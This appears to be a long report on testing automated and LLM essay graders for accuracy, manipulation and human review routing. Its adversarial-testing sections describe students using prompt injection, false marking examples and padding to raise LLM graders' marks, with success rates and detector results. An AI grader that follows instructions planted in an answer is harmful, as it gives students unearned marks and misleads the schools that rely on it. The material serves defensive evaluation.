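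When OpRaise had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, they gave almost the same marks each time. They also agreed better with one another than with people. But like Gayed's model, they all pulled marks towards the middle. On average, each gave too little to essays that people had marked at 75 and too much to essays marked at 50, and combining the models did not help. The models also gave somewhat higher marks for length, complex sentences and varied vocabulary, which made almost no difference to the marks people gave.

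*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger version of the same pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The human average was 66.1, and the LLM average ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher, depending on the model and the instructions. Differences on individual essays were larger, with overall marks up to 24 below or 21 above the human mark. Times Higher Education reported a gap of 40 marks on one essay, but in the paper that gap is for a single criterion, organisation. The paper's statistical model predicts an LLM mark about 16 above the human mark for an essay at 50 and about 13 below it for an essay at 80, so the two essays would get almost the same LLM mark.

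Some of this effect comes from the design. Each essay had only one human marker, and the researchers chose essays from across the range of marks, so luck probably played a part in the most extreme human marks. A second person would also have marked those essays closer to the middle, but would have been very unlikely to give a 50 and an 80 nearly the same mark. OpRaise did not choose essays by their marks, and still found that the models' marks had only 0.47 to 0.82 of the human spread. A marker who made fewer random errors than people do would also have a narrower spread, which might explain the 0.82 but hardly the 0.47.

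Other studies have found better results. Kay and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Flodén in which ChatGPT's exam grades correlated strongly with teachers' grades, and several studies of shorter texts in which LLM marks were reproducible and in line with human marks. The findings on short texts are plausible, since a short answer leaves less room for judgement. A strong correlation is weaker evidence, because a grader can squeeze all its marks into a narrow range and still correlate strongly with teachers. Models newer than those in both 2026 studies are available, and some may mark better. OpRaise found that the models came close to human agreement at one of its three universities, so a team that had tested them only there might have recommended them to the other two.

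### Why the pull towards the middle matters at boundaries

Suppose that human marks average 60 and that a machine moves every mark halfway towards 60, with no other error. The machine's marks also average 60, so the SMD is 0. Their spread is half that of the human marks, so the QWK is 2 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. The machine comfortably passes the limits of 0.15 for SMD and 0.70 for QWK.

At most British universities 70 earns a First, the highest class of degree, and 40 is the usual pass mark. This machine gives an essay worth 75 a mark of 67.5. An essay must be worth 80 to get a 70, so nearly all the essays that deserve a First miss it. An essay worth 25 gets 42.5 and passes. The error is largest for the best and worst students, and it always lowers marks near the First boundary and raises them near the pass boundary. OpRaise therefore considered its models least accurate at the boundaries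 between a First and an upper second and between a pass and a fail.

The shift is small near the average, but marks there are closer together. An essay worth 64 gets 62, which is two marks above the boundary at 60 instead of four, so a small random error is more likely to drop it into the class below.

Comparing the two spreads would catch this machine, because the human spread is twice the machine's and the limit is 1.5 times. But a machine that kept 70% of the human spread would pass that check too, with a QWK of 0.94. An essay would still need to be worth more than 74 to get a First. Only a separate count at each grade boundary shows how many students are affected.

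Stretching the machine's marks to match the human spread would work perfectly in this invented example, but real LLM marks also put the essays in a different order from human marks. In OpRaise's results, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 at Cambridge and only 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan. Stretching the marks does not change the order, so essays would again receive top marks, but some of them would be the wrong essays.

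### A new task needs a new trial

New Hampshire had used automatic scoring for most of its school writing tests for at least five years when it went back to human markers in 2024. According to Gibson's New Hampshire Public Radio report, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, the state switched because its contractor, Cambium, had not yet trained the scoring engine on new writing tasks, some of which asked for a story instead of a persuasive essay. The state planned to use that year's human marks to train the engine for later years.

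Features that went with high marks on one task may not do so on another. Phrases such as "for this reason" may accompany a good argument in a persuasive essay but have no connection with quality in a story. An engine trained without marked stories can't learn this difference. Cambium also supplies the engine in Texas, and retrains it there even when the question stays the same. The engine starts each season with a model built from earlier trials of the question. Cambium then rebuilds the model with answers from the live test so that it reflects how pupils write and how raters mark that year.

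Each new task needs a new trial, which staff may be tempted to skip because an LLM grader can mark any task immediately. OpRaise found large differences between universities within a single subject, so it advises each institution to test the exact system it plans to use on its own assessments. Settings that look trivial can also affect marks. In Kay and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 Instant's average was 3.6 marks below the human average when it had only the essay and the criteria, but 7.3 above when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. The approval should therefore specify the task, the criteria, the student population, the model version, the prompt and the way staff submit the answers. A change in any of these calls for at least a short new trial. Later checks during use cover unplanned changes.

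### What 60 essays can show

Large agencies can test a grader on thousands of answers, but a university department usually can't. Suppose a course has 600 students who each write one essay, marked out of 100. The department picks 60 essays at random and has two people mark them blind. The human marks have a standard deviation of 8, and the differences between machine and human marks have a standard deviation of 6.5, which corresponds to an average gap of about 5.2 marks. The table shows some encouraging results the department might get, with the approximate range of true values compatible with each at the 95% level.

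| Measure | Result in the sample | What could be true of all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and person give the same grade | 42 of 60 (70%) | 58 to 80%, so 120 to 250 students get a different grade |
| QWK | 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Average difference, all students | 0 marks | Up to 1.7 marks too harsh or too generous |
| Average difference, 9 students with English as a second language | 0 marks | Up to 5 marks too harsh or too generous |
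| Errors of 20 marks or more | None | Up to nearly 30 students |

The sample is too small to approve the grader for marking alone. Even if the average marks in the sample are identical, the true SMD could be 0.2, which is over the limit. Human agreement is as uncertain as the machine's, so the department cannot tell whether the machine's agreement is 0.10 lower than a second person's or equal to it. If 5% of students fail, the sample will contain about three failing essays, too few to assess the grader at the pass/fail boundary.

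A sample of sixty essays is enough to reject a bad grader. If the machine graded only 21 of them correctly, its true accuracy would be somewhere between 24 and 48%, and there would be little point in marking more. An average that is seven marks too high, or a spread half as wide as it should be, would also be obvious.

A larger trial takes much more marking time. If an essay takes 20 minutes to mark, marking 60 essays twice takes 40 hours. Marking 200 twice takes 133 hours and only narrows the range for QWK to about 0.62 to 0.76. Marking all 600 essays once takes 200 hours, so the larger trial uses up two-thirds of the time that the grader could save in its first year. That can be worthwhile for a task that the department sets every year, but not for one that it will set only once.

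Extra marking helps most where the random sample has few essays. The course has about 90 students with English as a second language, and marking all their essays twice would narrow the range for their average from 5 marks either way to about 1.4. If the question has not changed, last year's failing scripts and Firsts can make up for the shortage of essays at the boundaries. Meanwhile, a grader tested on only 60 essays could still serve as a check, the "second pair of eyes" that the University of Cambridge (2026) suggested when announcing the OpRaise report.

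## Testing the grader against attempts to fool it

The answers in an accuracy trial usually come from students who were writing for a human marker. Once students know that software will mark their work, some will write for the software. Adversarial testing shows in advance how much they could raise their marks by doing so.

### The kinds of weakness

A grader that has learned to associate length with quality may reward padding. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), which tests LLM-based scoring, cites an earlier experiment by Ravindran and Choi on a neural-network engine. In that experiment, repeating a response's own text changed its score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

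Fluent nonsense can be grammatical and full of academic vocabulary, so an engine that measures only grammar and vocabulary can't detect it. Text copied from the question is always on topic, so an engine that judges relevance by shared words may give the student credit for it. A keyword list contains the terms of a good answer but doesn't state how they relate. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that students were fooling older short-answer graders with disorganised lists of this kind before LLMs appeared.

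Prompt injection affects only LLM graders, because other kinds of grader don't follow written instructions. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* tested it by adding an instruction to exam essays and having an LLM mark them using a prompt with no protection against injection. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

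The main weakness of program graders is that code can pass the tests without solving the problem, whether or not the student intended this. The student's code also runs on the grader's computer, so if the grader is carelessly installed, the code may be able to access the expected outputs or the recorded marks.

### What happened to e-rater

E-rater, ETS's scoring engine, has the longest public record of such testing. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writers to fool it while ETS was considering it for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises the results. The 27 writers, who included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists, read a description of how the engine worked, then wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers marked the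 essays without knowing what each writer intended.

The writers expected 30 of the essays to get a higher mark from e-rater than from the readers, and 26 did. For eight of these, e-rater's mark was too high by two points or more on a six-point scale. The largest gaps came from repeating whole paragraphs. Of the 24 essays meant to get a lower mark from e-rater than from the readers, only 10 did. On these 63 essays, e-rater came within a point of the readers about 65% of the time. In another study from the same period, on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students writing normally, the figure was 93%, so that result alone would have made the engine look accurate.

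In 2014 Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates wrote a program that generates a long, meaningless essay from up to three keywords. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that he submitted its output to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. Of 38 essays that received marks, 16 got the maximum of 6 and none got less than 4. All but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. The site gave another essay 0 for being off topic, according to *BABEL Generator*, Perelman's web page about the experiment.

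These essays would probably not have done so well in the real exam. Wendler and Bridgeman explain that a person also read every GRE essay, and that a second person read it if the first person's mark was far from e-rater's. The final mark came only from people. Perelman's result therefore counts against letting such an engine mark essays alone, but much less against using it to check a person's marks.

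ETS responded to weaknesses with flags that send unusual essays to a person. After the 2001 study it added flags for repetition and for essays with little connection to the question. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, added a detector for the output of Perelman's program. It separated that output from genuine essays without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 answers from real tests, and human markers had already given all 76 the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

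Perelman objects that no student could run his program in an exam room. Students could still memorise rare words and inflate their prose, and he doubts that the detector would catch them. He also points out that the updated engine still gave moderate to high scores to the nonsense essays it flagged, with nearly all of them getting 5 out of 6 on one task. If a flag misses such an essay, the scoring model therefore provides little protection. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty in the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine*, found that some flags identified hard-to-score answers more consistently than others.

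Not every suspected trick works. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90% of the essays kept the same score. They also describe Higgins and Heilman's test of three short-answer engines, where the effects of length, copied question words and academic vocabulary varied greatly between engines. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the engines' designs alone, so a school can't rely on a test of a different grader.

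### How to run the test

The team starts by listing what a student could know and submit: whether the marking criteria are public, whether students can upload files or only type, whether they get more than one attempt, and whether they see comments as well as a mark. A practice site that runs the same grader lets students, or the companies that coach them, experiment before the exam. Tricks that work will spread, so the team should assume that students know more than any one of them is likely to discover alone.

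Next, the team takes real answers from across the range of marks and makes altered versions for each kind of weakness. Weak answers are especially important, since an answer with full marks cannot gain more. Each version should change only one thing, so the cause of a gain is clear. *YESciEval* (2025), which tests LLMs as judges of science answers, is a useful model because it has both subtle and extreme alterations for each marking criterion. A grader may notice sports news added to a science answer but miss a sentence from a related topic.

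| Weakness | Version to test | Fair result | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Real answer made longer with no new content | Same mark or lower | Reduce the effect of length; send very long or repetitive answers to a person |
| Fluent nonsense | Meaningless text in place of an answer | Lowest mark | Add a check for coherence; send flagged answers to a person |
| Copied question text | Weak answer with parts of the question added | Mark earned by the student's own words | Remove copied text before marking |
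| Keyword list | Correct terms with no explanation | Marks only where the criteria reward naming a term | Add human-marked lists to the training set or the LLM's examples |
| Prompt injection | Real answer with text addressed to the grader | The mark for the answer alone | Add a separate detector; send flagged answers to a person |
| Code that only satisfies the tests | Program that passes known tests but fails the task | No credit for the unsolved part | Use hidden, freshly generated tests; keep student code away from test data and marks |

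The test also needs controls. An LLM may mark the same answer differently the second time, so the team should have it mark the unaltered answers twice and count how many get a higher mark by chance. A second control is to have it mark answers with harmless alterations. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that typing errors and inserted words made an LLM grader less accurate, and that replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most. Some of the synonyms had changed the meaning, so a person should check altered answers before the team uses them.

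Two figures then summarise the result for each weakness:

Share that gain = (altered answers with a higher mark than the original) ÷ (all altered answers)

Average gain = average of (altered mark − original mark) ÷ (highest possible mark − lowest possible mark)

The team should record both the average gain in marks and the number of answers that gain, because tricks with different effects can have the same average. Suppose that 100 answers are marked out of 20. A trick that adds 10 marks to ten answers and a trick that adds one mark to all 100 both produce an average gain of one mark, or 5% of the scale. The first rarely works but can turn a fail into a pass, while the second helps everyone a little. The team should also record the largest gains and the number of answers that cross a grade boundary.

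These formulas assume that the altered answer deserves the same mark as the original. Padding often makes an essay worse, so two people should mark a sample of the altered versions blind. If they lower a padded essay from 4 to 3 and the machine leaves it at 4, the machine's mark is one point too high, even though it did not change. Nonsense essays have no original, so testers compare the machine's mark directly with the human one.

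As in the accuracy trial, the team sets limits in advance, this time on the share of cases that gain marks and on the average gain. If the grader fails, whoever repairs it may study some of the failed cases, but a colleague keeps other cases back for the retest. The colleague should also write new cases without discussing them with the repairer. The team then has to repeat the accuracy trial, because a repair can change the marks of honest answers. For example, a strict limit on repetition might penalise students who repeat a technical term because no other word is accurate.

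### Defences against prompt injection

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested attacks and defences using 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing. They assumed a student who could add text to an answer but submitted it only once, saw only the mark, and did not know the model, its instructions or the criteria. The same added text therefore had to work on any question.

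Five LLMs marked the answers: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks used hand-written instructions, instructions refined by another LLM, or false examples of marking. On average, 56.9% of altered answers gained marks. Claude resisted both kinds of instruction, which raised its marks on fewer than 10% of answers, but false examples raised its marks too. The refined instructions did worse than the hand-written ones, apparently because a mark alone doesn't show why an attempt failed. Detailed comments from a grader might help attackers improve their attempts.

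The simplest defence is a warning in the grader's instructions. Li and colleagues found that warnings reduced the gains from hand-written instructions and false examples, and changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1%. But more than 30% of altered answers still gained marks with every model except Claude. The position of a warning may also matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer roughly halved the model's attention to a hand-written instruction, while warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 30%. Attention is an internal measure of how heavily a model draws on each part of its input, so it is only indirect evidence about marks, and this result comes from one small model.

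A separate detector did much better. This is a model that reads each answer before the grader does and holds back any that look suspicious. The best detector, PIGuard, caught 94% of the hand-written instructions and 88% of the refined ones, but only 78% of the false examples, which look least like ordinary prompt injection. The table shows the share of altered answers that still gained marks under each defence.

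| Grader | Hand-written, with warnings | Hand-written, with detector | False examples, with warnings | False examples, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The detector's figures are correct only if every answer it catches then gets the mark it would have had without the added text. In practice, somebody has to remove the text or mark the answer by hand. The detector will also stop some honest answers, and how many depends heavily on how rare cheating is, as the calculation in a later section shows.

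The average of 56.9% is a poor forecast for any particular school. Two of the five models are far smaller than those a testing agency would probably choose, yet they count as much in the average as the others. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are lighter versions of their makers' models, and newer models may resist better. But the attacks were fairly simple, and the researchers left out more sophisticated ones that involve training a model. The ranking of the two defences is more convincing than the exact percentages, because fewer gains remained with the detector than with the warnings for all five graders in the table. A school can use both, since warnings add almost no expense.

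### What counts as a successful attack

*GradingAttack* instead measures success by the share of the grader's outputs that contain the result the attacker wanted. It also adds a camouflage score, intended to reward attacks that succeed while leaving the grader's overall accuracy almost unchanged. An attack can do this by making the grader accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, so that the errors balance. Li, Filippov and colleagues criticise the paper for looking only at how far an attack reduces grading accuracy, which is not quite right given these measures.

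No student would want a correct answer marked wrong, so this score measures sabotage better than cheating. Another drawback for an exam board is that the success rate includes wrong answers the grader would have accepted without an attack. *GradingAttack* also reports the increase in wrong answers accepted after each attack, which is closer to what a board needs to know.

A test's design matters as much as how it measures success. *GradingAttack* tested seven open models of modest size, and LLMs had written the "student" answers in four of its five collections. Its main attack added text to the end of the grading prompt, which a student normally can't reach. In one comparison, on mathematics problems from China's university entrance exam, about 49% of these attacks succeeded. When the added text was directly beside the student's answer, the rate fell to between 15 and 30%. The higher figure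 is therefore relevant to a board only if an attacker could access its grading software.

The camouflage score is still useful as a warning that averages can hide successful attacks. If 10 students in a year group of 1,000 each gain five marks through prompt injection, the year's average rises by only 0.05 marks. Staff who watch only the average, or the overall agreement with human markers, will not notice. For a release decision, the share of attempts that gain marks and the average gain are better measures, because they show how much a student would benefit from trying the trick.

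### A worked release decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A college wants an LLM grader to mark short answers out of 10, with unusual answers going to a teacher. The team takes 200 real answers and makes four altered versions of each. The grader has already given 0 to a separate set of nonsense answers. The release rule has three parts, and every kind of weakness must meet all of them:

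- the share that gain is no more than 5 percentage points above the share that gain when the grader simply marks the original answers again;
- the average gain is no more than 0.2 marks;
- no answer gains three marks or more.

| Version (200 answers each) | Share that gain | Average gain (marks) | Gains of 3 marks or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers marked again | 8% | 0.0 | 0 | Control |
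| Copied question text | 10% | 0.0 | 0 | Pass |
| Keyword list | 11% | 0.1 | 0 | Pass |
| Padding | 22% | 0.3 | 0 | Fail |
| Prompt injection | 46% | 2.1 | 58 | Fail |

A technician rewrites the criteria so that length earns no marks, and adds a detector that sends suspicious answers to a teacher. If an answer goes to a teacher, the team counts the attempt to fool the grader as having gained no marks. The team then repeats the failed tests, first with the cases the technician has studied and then with cases a colleague has written separately.

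| Retest | Share that gain | Average gain (marks) | Gains of 3 marks or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, known cases | 9% | 0.0 | 0 | Pass |
| Padding, new cases | 12% | 0.1 | 0 | Pass |
| Prompt injection, known cases | 4% | 0.0 | 0 | Pass |
| Prompt injection, new cases | 17% | 0.7 | 21 | Fail |

If the team had tested only the known cases, it would have released the grader, but under its own rule it can't. The technician may try again, but the 21 large gains are now known cases too, so the next retest needs another new set. In the meantime, the college could use the grader for practice or to check marks given by teachers. If a teacher marks every answer, prompt injection can only hide a disagreement between the teacher and the grader or create a false one.

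The grader passed the padding test, but the true share could be above the 13% limit. The observed share was 12% in a sample of 200 answers, which is compatible with a true share of about 8 to 17%. A stricter rule would require that whole range to lie below the limit, and meeting it would take a larger sample or a better grader.

### Why a passed test doesn't prove that a grader is secure

An accuracy trial works because next year's honest answers will probably resemble this year's, so the team can estimate the grader's accuracy from a random sample. But people who try to fool a grader deliberately look for methods the testers missed and keep using any they find. Testing more answers makes the result for each known trick more precise but provides no information about other tricks.

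An average over many tricks is misleading because it can hide one that works. Suppose a team tries 20 tricks, of which 19 never work and one raises the mark of 90% of answers. The average success rate is only 4.5%, but a student who knows the working trick has a 90% chance of a higher mark. The team should judge the grader by the most successful trick and treat the average as background.

Li and colleagues' comparison of detectors shows that a narrow test can be badly misleading. OSS-Guard caught 96% of the hand-written instructions, slightly more than PIGuard did, so a school that had tested only those might well have chosen it. But it caught only 7% of the refined instructions and 3% of the false examples. Similarly, the perfect result of ETS's detector on the output of Perelman's program is little evidence that it would catch a student who has memorised impressive phrases. Cahill and colleagues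 accept that developers will not think of everything, and they began work on a more general measure of whether the words in an essay belong together. It partly separated nonsense from honest essays, with results that varied by task.

Program graders have the same problem in a simpler form once students have seen a fixed set of tests. Generating new inputs for each submission and comparing its outputs with those of a correct solution catches code that only prints the expected outputs. If the generator never produces a certain kind of input, such as an empty list, that case goes untested, so somebody still has to think about which cases matter.

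A school can keep its test useful by holding some cases back, adding new ones every term and inviting people who did not build the grader to attack it. Students who enjoy this sort of challenge are often good at it, but they should have permission and their attempts shouldn't count towards a grade. The team should run the whole test again after any change that would call for a new accuracy trial. It also needs ways to detect tricks in live answers, because some will get past any test before release.

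## Choosing which answers a person reads

Testing before release misses some errors and tricks, so an agency that lets a grader mark alone usually still has people read some of the answers, selected by routing rules. Readers are expensive, so the aim is to use their time where it corrects the most wrong marks, or the most harmful ones.

### Five routing rules

| Rule | What it finds | What it misses |
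|---|---|---|
| Random sample | How often the grader and people differ; some faults that nobody expected | Most individual errors: a 10% sample leaves about 90% of them |
| Low confidence | Answers that could plausibly get either of two marks | Wrong marks given with high confidence |
| Unusual answer | Blank, copied, off-topic or strange text | Ordinary-looking answers with wrong marks |
| Near a grade boundary | Small errors that would change a result | Large errors that move a student far from the boundary |
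| Every answer | Every error that a reader notices | Errors that readers make themselves |

The low-confidence rule misses wrong marks that the grader gives with high confidence, because the confidence score is based on answers that people have already marked. Suppose a grader rewards length, and hardly any students in its training set padded their essays. A padded essay will resemble the long essays that earned a clear 5, so it gets a 5 with high confidence and nobody reads it. The rule also misses errors that the grader shares with human markers, because the confidence score predicts only whether the grader's mark matches a human's.

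Checking a random sample is a slow way to correct marks. If a fault affects 10 of 10,000 answers, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, but on average it corrects only one. Random sampling is still useful because it includes answers that look normal, so it shows how many errors the other rules miss.

Low confidence in a mark is different from nearness to a grade boundary, though the two are easy to confuse. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a public guide to marking in the state's tests, explains that low-confidence answers often lie on the border between two score points (marks for a single answer, such as 1 or 2 out of 3). A student whose essay falls between a 1 and a 2 may be far from the pass mark for the whole test, while another may be one point short of it with answers that the engine marked confidently.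 A rule that sends answers to a person when the student is near a grade boundary therefore needs the student's total, so it can run only after everything else has been marked.

Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, said in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* that a person should reassess the writing of every student who fails a machine-marked section. This one-sided version of the boundary rule would find marks that are too low but never those that are too high. That is reasonable for a graduation test, where wrongly failing a student does more harm than wrongly passing one.

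When an agency has no tested automatic grader, it falls back on having people read every answer, as New Hampshire did in 2024. From around 2016, New Jersey had one person and one automatic grader mark each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two marks differed widely.

### The Texas design, step by step

In spring 2024, Texas routed 9.69 million written answers from its reading and writing tests. The Texas Education Agency's technical report sets out four steps:

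1. The engine gives a zero to any answer with one of six condition codes. These cover blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", text mainly in Spanish, too few words, text repeated over and over, and text copied from the question or reading passage. No person reads these answers.
2. About 10% of the remaining answers go to people at random.
3. Answers with one of three other codes go to expert markers. One code is for vocabulary that the engine did not meet in training. Another is for odd scores, as when the engine's two models differ by more than a point or a very short essay gets more than the minimum. The third is for answers to which a person would probably give a condition code, according to a statistical model.
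4. Answers with a confidence score below the 10th percentile go to people.

| Route | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 927,000 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answers | 222,000 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,589,000 | 16.4% |
| All answers read by people | 2,738,000 | 28.2% |
| Engine only, including automatic zeros | 6,953,000 | 71.8% |

The human mark is final whenever a person reads the answer, and readers do not see the engine's mark. Two people read each essay sent to human readers, and an expert settles the mark if theirs differ by more than a point. Only a quarter of the short answers sent to human readers get a second reading, so one person decides the final mark for most of them.

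The low-confidence share is well above 10% because the engine flagged about a tenth of the answers before it was retrained on live answers and about a tenth afterwards, and the two groups only partly overlapped. Cambium retrained the engine a few days after the test closed, so people read some answers because the earlier version had flagged them, even though its marks never counted. The agency is considering using only the final version to choose answers for human reading, but readers could not then start on these answers until the test was over.

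### How the confidence model works

A scoring engine typically gives each possible mark a probability. It might give one answer a 90% probability of being a 2, and another a 46% probability of being a 1 and 44% of being a 2. The engine reports one mark for each answer, but the second mark is much less certain.

To turn such outputs into a confidence score, Cambium fitted a probit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to human-marked answers that it had not used to train the engine. The model uses the pattern of the engine's outputs to estimate the chance that the engine's mark matches the final human mark. Essays have one such model for ideas and another for conventions. Cambium puts the two results on a common scale and adds them, then ranks each answer against the others as a percentile.

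A percentile identifies the most doubtful answers but doesn't measure how doubtful they are, so the rule sends roughly a tenth of answers to people whether the engine marks a question almost perfectly or badly. Adding the two essay scores can also hide doubt, because high confidence about grammar can cancel low confidence about ideas. The samples can also be small. The tenth-grade essay question had only 376 responses for this purpose, so about 38 of them determined the cutoff for the bottom tenth.

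### What people found in the routed answers

The condition codes that went to experts differed greatly. Experts gave zeros to between 97 and 100% of the 65,000 answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, depending on the question. The agency may stop sending these answers to people. That would save a lot of expert time and do little harm, though about 3% of the 1,868 third-grade essays with this code earned at least a point for ideas, so roughly 50 children would have lost marks.

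The code for odd scores covered nearly 30,000 essays, and their marks ranged widely. In third grade, experts gave only 8% of them a zero for ideas. In sixth grade, they gave 48% a zero, but 14% got 5 or 6 out of 6. The statistical code was also an unreliable sign of a worthless answer. It flagged 532 fourth-grade essays, and about half of them earned marks for ideas. Automatically giving a zero to every essay with these codes would have denied marks to many that deserved them, and Texas found this out only because people read the essays.

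On low-confidence short answers, the engine matched the final human mark 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 87.1% in the random sample, so the confidence score does pick out harder answers. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this rule sent readers about 19% of the short answers it could choose from, and that these included about 40% of the disagreements between the engine and people in that group. The same number of answers chosen at random would have included about 19% of the disagreements. The calculation also implies that the engine's mark would differ from a human's on about 9% of the short answers that passed all the checks, though some of those differences would be the human's mistake.

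The engine did much worse on low-confidence essays. It matched the human score for ideas on 33 to 50% of them, depending on the grade. QWK fell below 0.70 on 14 of the 16 combinations of essay question and criterion. For conventions in the tenth-grade essay, 30% of the engine's scores were at least two points from the human score.

### Zeros that nobody checks

No person checks the answers that receive one of the six codes in the first step. These codes accounted for under 2% of short answers but about 10% of essays, or roughly 320,000 essays. The share was highest in third grade, where 15.7% of essays got an automatic zero. That is about 56,000 children, most of them eight or nine years old. About 34,000 of them wrote eight words or fewer, and 19,000 submitted essays in which at least 80% of the text exactly matched the passage, question or directions.

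Most of these zeros are probably right, since an eight-word answer is unlikely to earn marks as an essay. But a blank or very short answer can also mean that the software failed to save all of what the student wrote. A child who quotes 81 words of evidence and adds 19 of her own gets a zero, however good her own words are. Someone who writes in Spanish on the English-language test also gets a zero, although people read every answer on the Spanish-language version.

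Texas removed these zeros before drawing the random sample, so the sample provides no evidence about them. In third grade the sample was 8.5% of all essays, about a tenth of the 84% that remained. The agency chose the codes and their thresholds using answers from 2023 and judgements about what the marking criteria require. Its 2024 results include human marks for the three routed codes but none for the six automatic ones.

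The technical report shows that people do not read these essays, but two guides could easily lead teachers to believe that they do. The agency's 2023 guide lists blank, very short and copied answers among those with condition codes, and says that answers with condition codes go to trained scorers. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for Texas schools, also counts these answers among the 25% or more that people read.

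A small random sample of the automatic zeros would close most of this gap. If people read 300 and agreed with every zero, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to 560 wrong zeros in third grade. If they read 3,000 and agreed with every zero, the rate would probably be below 0.1%, or up to about 56 wrong zeros. People could read them quickly because many are only a few words long.

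### When a person's mark is worth having

A low confidence score means that the grader may be wrong, but the answer may be just as hard for a person. The benefit of a reading depends on the difference between the two:

Benefit of a reading = (chance that the grader is wrong − chance that the reader is wrong) × harm done by a wrong mark

The Texas results show how much this difference varies. The table compares four questions, using only low-confidence answers.

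| Question | Low-confidence answers read | Two people agree | Engine matches final human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth grade, reading answer out of 2 | 71,885 | 77% | 60% |
| Ninth grade, reading answer out of 2 | 80,524 | 78% | 64% |
| Ninth grade, rewritten sentence out of 1 | 75,321 | 95% | 95% |
| Seventh grade, rewritten sentence out of 1 | 59,890 | 90% | 90% |

On the reading questions, people agreed with each other far more often than the engine agreed with them, so human reading probably corrected many marks. On the rewritten sentences, the engine did as well as a second person. Texas used some 135,000 human readings on those two questions, and many of them would have been more useful elsewhere. The rule did not allow for this difference because it sends people about the same share of answers to every question.

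Averaged over all eight essay questions and both criteria, two people gave a low-confidence essay the same mark only 55% of the time. The engine's two models matched a person 52% and 55% of the time. A single reader would therefore have been little more consistent than the engine, which makes the case for sending these essays to people less obvious. However, the engine made systematic errors on them. In ninth grade, it averaged 1.83 out of 4 for conventions, while people averaged 2.27. In fourth grade, it averaged 2.52 out of 6 for ideas, while people averaged 2.09. Human reading removed these systematic differences, and the second reader and the expert made the marks more consistent.

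### Confidence scores from LLM graders

An LLM grader does not come with a confidence model trained on human marks for the task. An operator can ask the LLM for a confidence level, but marks given with 90% confidence may not match human marks nine times in ten. Instead, operators often have the LLM mark an answer several times and send it to a person if the marks differ.

OpRaise's results suggest that this substitute is weak, because its models gave nearly the same marks each time but often disagreed with people. Repeating the marking can't detect a pull towards the middle of the scale, because the pull is the same every time. If a model gave 67 five times to an essay worth 80, the model would seem confident and the mark would seem correct.

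Comparing several LLMs is a little better, since a weakness of one model may not affect the others. If the models disagree about an essay, that is a good reason for a person to read it. But models can also share a weakness, as in OpRaise, where they all pulled scores towards the middle, so agreement between them is a poor reason to skip an essay.

A school can test any confidence score on answers that people have already marked. It sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into five equal groups and counts how often the grader matches the human mark in each. With 200 answers, a match rate of 50% in the lowest group and 85% in the highest would be good evidence that the score is useful. With 60 answers, each group has only 12, and a match rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 79%. A small department can't establish that a confidence score works, so it should rely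 more on having people read a random sample of answers and those with marks near grade boundaries. The school needs to repeat this check for each new task, as it does the accuracy trial.

### New Jersey and Ohio

New Jersey introduced new tests in spring 2026, supplied by Cambium. A state spokesman told Government Technology that people would review answers flagged as "unusual" or "borderline", and Cambium assumed in its proposal that 25% of answers would go to human markers. The year before, an engine alone had marked about 90% of essays. If Cambium's assumption held, people read a larger share of the writing in 2026, although news of the plan had caused concern about AI marking.

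New Jersey's documents give families little of this information. In the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the answer to "How will writing be scored?" describes the marking criteria but does not mention the scoring engine or the rules for sending answers to a human reader. In *NJDOE OPRA Request W253184* (2026), the department's reply to a public-records request, officials said a request for records on how answers become scale scores was too broad.

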